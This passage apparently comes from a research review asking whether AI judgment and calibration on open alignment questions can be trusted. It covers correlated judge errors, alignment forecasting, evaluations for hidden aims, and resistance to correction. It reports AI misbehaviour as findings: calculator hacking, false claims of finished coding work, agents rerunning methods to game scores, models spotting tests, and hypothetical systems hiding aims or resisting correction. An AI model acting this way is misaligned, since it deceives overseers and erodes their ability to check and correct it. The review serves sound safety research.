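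Retractions are a clearer sign of serious problems, but models often fail to identify them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models classified between 82% and 88% of the articles as not retracted. This mainly tests memory, and it shows that models can fail to recall a public outcome even when it could have appeared in their training text. Models seem no better at judging the quality of retracted articles. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* cites work in which ChatGPT's quality reports on such articles didn't mention the relevant problems.

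### Ideas before and after the experiments

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether experts can recognise a good idea in advance. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, spending about 100 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. All 43 ideas were about language models, and six concerned safety. Experts had rated the ideas from 1 to 10 beforehand, and 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

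| Rating | Mean before | Mean after | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |

The experts overrated the AI ideas and were poor at ranking the ideas within each group. Their predictions of how effective the human ideas would be were almost exactly right on average, but were of little use for telling which ideas would work. The groups are small, however, so the true correlations for the overall ratings could be as high as about 0.3 for AI ideas and 0.6 for human ones.

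The reviewers' comments suggest a reason for the gap. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed an idea would work when they rated it. Afterwards, they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. A model could therefore match experts' ratings of untested ideas perfectly and still be nearly useless for choosing which experiment to run.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer each. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. These graders knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but they gave specific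 reasons, such as that an agent had drawn general conclusions from a few failed tests.

While working, each agent could send its draft to another instance of the model, which saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. Kirgis and colleagues note that this doesn't show the reviewer was accurate, because one that rejects everything would have done the same on two bad papers. The reviews also listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, so the agents didn't treat the serious ones as more important. One outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

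### Agreement among model judges

A scientist might hope to get a more reliable judgment by asking several models. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If n judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, their average contains about as much information as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten judges, made by giving each of five open models two different prompts. The judges chose the better of two answers to ordinary prompts, and a judge made an error when its choice differed from the data set's label. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. As n grows, the formula approaches 1 / ρ, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five.

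Errors were more correlated among better models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 agreed with the labels about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the formula the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten open judges. The formula measures how much independent information the judges add, not how accurate their majority will be.

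Wrong labels could explain some of the correlation among the best models. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and each of three judges independently misjudges 3% of the pairs. Each judge would then disagree with the labels on about 8% of the pairs, and the judges' apparent errors would correlate at about 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among the open judges, but those judges make many more mistakes of their own.

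This problem would be worse for research papers, where reviewers often disagree about what the label should be. If three models all reject a paper that a committee accepted, the models may share a blind spot, or the committee may have been wrong. Huang and Zhou cite a study of reviews for 19,490 ICLR 2026 submissions, in which Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers agreed with one another excessively.

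### How well graders know when they are right

A rating is easier to use if it comes with a calibrated confidence. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on marking students' science answers. Each model decided whether an answer met one item on a marking scheme, so the task had a much clearer standard than judging research. The models were right about 74% of the time on average.

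| Reading | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.166 | 0.223 |
| Sampled (five answers) | 0.229 | 0.241 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.244 |

Stated confidence was the best-calibrated measure, but always stating the model's average accuracy would have given a better Brier score (about 0.19). The best-calibrated model, gpt-oss-120b, had an ECE of 0.100 for its stated confidence. The models were nearly always confident, with about 86% of stated and token-probability confidences above 0.8 and all five sampled answers agreeing in 89.5% of cases. Confidence was also a poor guide to which decisions were correct, with average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.66.

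There is less evidence on models' confidence in their ratings of research. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 96,800 articles from the UK's national assessment of research. When the model stated a percentage for each possible score, averages based on those percentages ranked the articles less accurately than its ordinary scores did. Averages based on its token probabilities ranked them slightly more accurately than the ordinary scores. Thelwall judged accuracy against the average quality score of the department that submitted each article, so the test couldn't measure how well the model ranked articles from the same department.

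The token probabilities were also fairly close to how often ChatGPT gave each score, so they were calibrated to the model's own ratings rather than to the quality of the articles.

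## Grounds for expecting calibration on open alignment questions

Researchers can answer some alignment questions with an afternoon's experiment, but others may stay open until a mistake has done serious harm. Whether a model's confidence on a question deserves trust may therefore depend on what could show its answer to be wrong.

A scientist can have four grounds for expecting a model to be calibrated on open alignment questions. The model may have a general ability to judge its own reliability. It may have done well on similar questions that have since been resolved. Outcomes may arrive often enough for someone to notice errors and correct them. And there may be enough past outcomes to fit a recalibration curve. The table applies these grounds to four typical questions.

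| Question | What could show an answer wrong | General ability | Similar resolved questions | Feedback | Recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this fix lower a benchmark failure rate? | One experiment | Testable | Many | Within hours or days | Yes |
| Will this probe still work on the next model? | The next model | Testable, but slowly | Some, from earlier models | Once per model | Only roughly |
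| Would this evaluation reveal a model that hides its aims? | A hidden aim that it missed | Has to be assumed | Only models trained to hide an aim | Only if another method finds the aim | Only for artificial cases |
| Would a system that accepts correction keep doing so as it grows more capable? | Resistance from a more capable system | Has to be assumed | Few, all from weaker systems | Possibly too late | No |

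### Will this fix lower a benchmark failure rate?

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop agreeing with users' mistakes, a failure called sycophancy, and asks an assistant whether a certain set of training examples will help. The developer can find out with one training run and one benchmark.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict whether a set of training examples will make a failure more common. This is hard to judge by reading the examples, because data with one narrow flaw can make a model misbehave in many other ways. The benchmark covers 17 target models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, each measured with 200 multiple-choice questions. A failure "emerged" if training made it significantly more common, and by more than harmless training would. The test set had 426 combinations of model, dataset and failure. Its models were stronger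 than those in the training set, and its datasets were different.

Frontier models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65 and an ECE of 0.11 to 0.12. Chen, Lee and colleagues did much better with a combined system. One model inspects the dataset, and another rates how strongly the dataset pushes towards the failure in question and towards misbehaviour in general. A logistic regression then combines these ratings with how often the failure emerged in earlier runs and how often the target model already shows it.

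| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, an open model, untrained | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers in its prompt | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Combined system | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| Always the base rate (22%) | 0.5 | 0.172 |

With the four numbers in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the combined system, but its probabilities scored worse than predicting the base rate for every case. This is consistent with the intermediate view, and adjusting the probabilities using past outcomes could correct it. That adjustment would help little without the four numbers, because the frontier models then had little ability to rank the cases.

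Models do better at predicting ordinary machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted each new score. Their predictions were right about whether the score would rise or fall in between 69% (Kimi K3) and 82% (Claude Opus 5.5) of cases.

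Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated large changes, because predictions rose by at most 0.61 units for each unit of actual change. But a calibrated forecaster's predictions would also vary less than the outcomes, since nobody can foresee luck. Calibration depends on the opposite slope, which is how much the actual change rises with the predicted one. It equals the share of variance explained divided by the published slope. For Opus 5.5 that is

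0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

and a calibrated forecaster would have 1. Each extra unit that Opus predicted went with only 0.8 units of actual change, so its predictions were slightly too bold, not too timid. For Kimi K3 the figure is 0.62.

Predicting well on one task was little guide to predicting well on the next. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variance on one task and 2% on another. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that both researchers and leading models often mispredicted the results of six AI safety experiments. In the natural sciences, however, *SciPredict* (2026) found that human experts were well calibrated on experimental outcomes, while models were badly calibrated.

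### Will this probe still work on the next model?

A probe that detects deception in today's model may fail on its successor, and nobody can check until the successor exists. Suppose researchers have 20 such probes and a model gives each an 80% chance of still working. One new model will decide all 20 forecasts together. If the outcomes have an average correlation of 0.3, the formula for dependent judges applies here too, and the 20 are worth

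20 / (1 + 19 · 0.3) ≈ 3

independent outcomes. Hayes and colleagues needed about 100 graded answers to recalibrate confidence in a new subject. At three per model, that would take more than 30 new models.

OpenAI has run a large-scale test of forecasts about a new model's behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They compared these rates with the rates seen after release, in 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results.

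Over three releases, the simulation's forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation overstates their accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the forecast did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

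The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Feedback exposed the problem and suggested a fix, as it did for the Chicago weather forecasters. These forecasts are measured rates, not a model's stated confidence, but a model could use them as evidence.

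### Would this evaluation reveal a model that hides its aims?

If an evaluation finds no hidden aim, the model may not have one or may have concealed it. Researchers can get partial evidence by training a model to have a hidden aim and checking whether the evaluation finds it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden aim, and the evaluation finds 90% of the aims that researchers have planted and never raises a false alarm. If it is equally good at finding aims that arise by accident, a model that passes has a hidden aim with probability

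(0.1 · 0.1) / (0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If it finds only 30% of accidental aims, the answer is 7.2%. Researchers can measure the 90% figure using planted aims, then test and recalibrate a model's confidence in it. The 30% figure could be wrong by any amount without anyone noticing.

One reason to expect the two rates to differ is that a model that wanted to hide something could behave well whenever it recognised a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use. It recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional evaluations and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for evaluations. Simulated deployments gave it far fewer cues that it was being tested, which makes them a better test, but they can reveal an aim only if the sampled conversations give the model a reason to act on it.

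### Would a system that accepts correction keep doing so?

Suppose an AI system has accepted correction 1,000 times, meaning that it let its developers retrain it or shut it down. It may accept correction at any level of capability, or only until it is capable enough to resist successfully. Both hypotheses predict the same 1,000 results, so the results don't change the odds between them. A model that is 90% confident the system will still accept correction once it can resist successfully has to get that number from general arguments about how training shapes behaviour, and no outcome so far has tested it.

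A gradual change would be easier to forecast than a sudden one, which past outcomes can't rule out. If each new model resisted correction slightly more often than the last, researchers could fit the trend, and the question would be much like the one about probes.

Rare failures are hard to forecast even when capability stays the same. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would contain such a failure with a probability of only about

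1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%

Asking the system to predict its own behaviour may not help either. When the target models in *Alignment Forecasting* predicted how further training would change their behaviour, their AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than chance. Chen, Lee and colleagues caution that these models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may be poor at forecasting in general.

### The case against, premise by premise

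In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case against relying on AI judgment on open alignment questions. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. The research ends in an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next model isn't pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if the agents aren't trying to mislead anyone.

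The argument starts from tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. This is weak evidence, because well-calibrated people are also confidently wrong sometimes, and the other waves physicists knew did need a medium. The study by Si and colleagues supports the premise better, because the experts as a group overrated AI-written ideas before seeing results. A model trained to satisfy such experts would probably learn the same optimism.

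Another premise is that researchers can't measure alignment directly and have to use proxies, such as honesty tests. The evidence for this is strong. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that a well-known study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that its researchers chose afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. A model could forecast one of these rates perfectly and be wrong about the other by a factor of three, and neither is the rate in ordinary use. Similarly, when Chen, Lee and colleagues used their forecasts to remove harmful training examples, this often reduced misalignment on their multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in longer conversations.

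Bowkis and colleagues also argue that a safety assessment has to combine many pieces of evidence that depend on one another. They imagine ten papers that all suggest a model is safe but share one assumption about how models behave. Suppose each paper reports a result that is certain if the model has no hidden objective and has a probability of one half if it does. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would lower the probability of a hidden objective to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the results would look reassuring either way. The probability is then

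(0.9 · 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) / (0.9 · 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

More papers of the same kind would hardly change it, since even an unlimited number would leave it at 1/11.

Checking papers in pairs may not reveal the dependence. Suppose either all three of a set of findings are wrong or exactly one is, which could be any of the three, and these four possibilities are equally likely. Each finding is wrong half the time and every pair is independent, yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth that full independence would imply. An agent could simplify the calculation by selecting a few key papers, but then the assessment depends on its judgment of which papers matter.

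This premise is mathematically correct, but how much harm it does depends on what the model knows. The best models that Shao and colleagues tested combined dependent reports almost perfectly when the prompt gave the exact correlation, but nobody can supply that number in alignment research. A careful model could still allow for the chance that a shared assumption is false, as in the example, so dependence doesn't make calibration impossible. But the model would need a good estimate of the 10%, which affects the answer more than all ten papers do.

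The premise with the least direct support is that errors by AI researchers will be harder to spot than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file so that the tested model can tell it is in a test.
- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
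- Agents can produce more research than people can review carefully.
- Some arguments about very capable systems may be too hard for people to follow.

Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors among the best model judges, which supports the point about shared mistakes. The glossed-over steps in the First Proof submissions fit the point about approval, since the proofs looked most careful where they were easiest. But the referees noticed those steps, and the researchers who graded the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues found specific faults in both papers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but their argument is about harder tasks. They cite developers' reports that models cheat or misreport more when a task is impossible. When given an impossible coding task, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished. None of this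 evidence compares how often reviewers miss errors in human and AI research of the same difficulty, which is what the premise needs.

Finally, Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment lacks safe feedback. In most sciences, later results expose a wrong judgment, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Their claim holds for questions about whether a model has hidden aims or resists correction, because the forecaster would learn of a mistake only through the outcome everyone wants to prevent. Those questions also fail Kahneman and Klein's feedback condition for trusting expert intuition. The claim is too broad for everyday failures. OpenAI, for example, released a model with far more calculator hacking than it had forecast, noticed the error, and could improve its forecasting method.

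### Turning claims into predictions

The best argument on the other side is that many open claims about alignment imply something about the next experiment. Let H be a hypothesis and E a possible result. Then

P(E) = P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not H) · (1 − P(H))

For example, the hypothesis H might be that a training method works because it removes a model's incentive to deceive, and the prediction E that the trained model stays honest in a new setting where deception is rewarded. Suppose E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if it isn't. A forecasting model that gives H 80% should then give E 78%, and one that gives H 40% should give E 54%. If a forecasting model is 80% confident in many such hypotheses and the predicted results occur only about half the time, its confidence in the hypotheses was probably too high.

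So researchers can test confidence in a claim they can't check directly. The test reveals little about H if E is almost as likely without H as with it, and researchers need to check those two conditional probabilities as well. For a system that might stop accepting correction only once it is much more capable, the two probabilities are equal in every experiment on today's systems, so the formula doesn't help.

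Training on outcomes also works, at least partly, as Inkling's improvement in *Alignment Forecasting* shows. In the same study, the combined system had an expected calibration error of 0.05 on stronger models and new datasets. Its performance levelled off after about 1,000 training examples, so collecting enough data for questions of this kind is feasible.

### What automated researchers have achieved

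AI agents can already make progress on alignment problems that have a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, write a short paper on its proposed method, and train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

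Each of the ten failures had one further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the highest-scoring method beat the original model on all ten. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed the original model in almost every comparison in automated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is some evidence against the strongest form of the objection about proxies, because methods chosen on one set of measures also did well on others.

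The agents' best methods also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had made proposals for. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours for each proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it.

These results show that the agents can find fixes, but not that they can predict which fixes will work. An agent can try 150 methods and keep the best without being calibrated, as long as it gets a reliable score at the end. Here, people had chosen and validated the benchmarks before the agents started. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

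The agents sometimes exploited even these fixed scores. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the reported methods had been flagged, but the monitoring may have missed some cheating.

### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

If people can't check answers to the hardest questions, developers could train models on related questions that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of tasks will have this effect. They also describe a narrower version of the idea: learning to predict the results of alignment experiments might teach a model to predict whether another model will scheme.

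*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes a theoretical case for training a system only to give honest probabilities, as close as possible to those that the evidence supports under the rules of probability. Its safety theorem assumes that few of the predictors with a given training loss would be harmful. The paper argues for this assumption but does not prove it for specific scenarios, and it lists calibrated approximation of those probabilities as an open problem.

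The experimental evidence partly supports expecting calibration to carry over to open questions. Training on mathematics improved models' confidence on trivia and science questions, and the fixes made by Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen. Variety seems to matter, because when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. But these tests all measured transfer between tasks that someone could check, so expecting transfer to uncheckable tasks is still an extrapolation.

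Bowkis and colleagues criticise the case for generalisation on two grounds. First, models already do well on some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing, but this may not be evidence of generalisation, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and models may have learned it directly from human feedback. Second, training on a substitute task may teach a model the wrong thing. Suppose developers want a model to design experiments that reveal dishonesty, and train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the model will still become good at predicting their results, and its calibration on them will look excellent.

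Developers could check whether calibration carries over to the hard task if they had a better way to judge that task. One idea is to split it into parts that people can judge, for example by having two models debate an answer until their disagreement comes down to one point. Bowkis and colleagues reply that some parts will still need expert judgment, and that existing methods don't include a way to recombine uncertain parts that depend on one another. They acknowledge that the approach could partly succeed, since splitting a task helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

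### Direct measurements and a feasible test

*Alignment Forecasting* tests models' calibration directly on alignment outcomes, but only for multiple-choice measures of behaviour after a short training run. There seems to be no comparable test of calibration on whether an evaluation would miss a hidden aim that arose naturally, or whether a more capable system would accept correction.

There is even less evidence on people. In 2024 the researcher Stephen Casper published probabilities for ten things that might appear in Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding interpretable patterns in a model's internal activity. He gave three at least 80% and the other seven at most 25%. According to the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, the three happened and the seven didn't. His Brier score was about 0.022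 (lower is better), compared with 0.21 for giving all ten the base rate of 30%. That is excellent, but ten forecasts about one paper are a small sample, and they concern what a company would publish, not whether its systems are safe.

A better test is feasible now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research that is too recent for a model to have seen. Researchers could collect alignment experiments with unpublished results, write down in advance what would count as success, and ask both models and alignment researchers for probabilities. Questions from one project tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of projects matters as much as the number of questions. With a correlation of 0.3 within each project, 200 questions from 40 projects of five questions each are worth

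200 / (1 + 4 · 0.3) ≈ 91

independent ones. That is enough to detect gross overconfidence and to fit a simple curve.

Automated researchers could supply many more forecasts with almost no extra work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents already had to finalize a written description of each method before seeing its result. If they had also stated a probability that the method would beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, the study would have produced about 1,600 forecasts.

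The most informative test would be to fit a recalibration curve only to questions that resolve quickly, such as whether a fix lowers a failure rate, and then score it on slower questions about the next model. Good performance there would be evidence that calibration carries over from quick questions to slow ones within alignment research. If the curve failed, it would be unreasonable to use it on questions about whether a model has hidden aims.

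To test forecasts about hidden aims, one team could plant aims in some models and not in others, while a second team and its AI assistants estimate how likely an evaluation is to find each one. The first team could vary how the aims arise, from direct instruction to side effects of ordinary training, and see whether the forecasts get worse as the aims become less artificial. To test forecasts about whether models accept correction, forecasters could see data only from weaker models and predict how often a stronger existing model resists correction, though this experiment can go no further than the strongest model that anyone can safely test.
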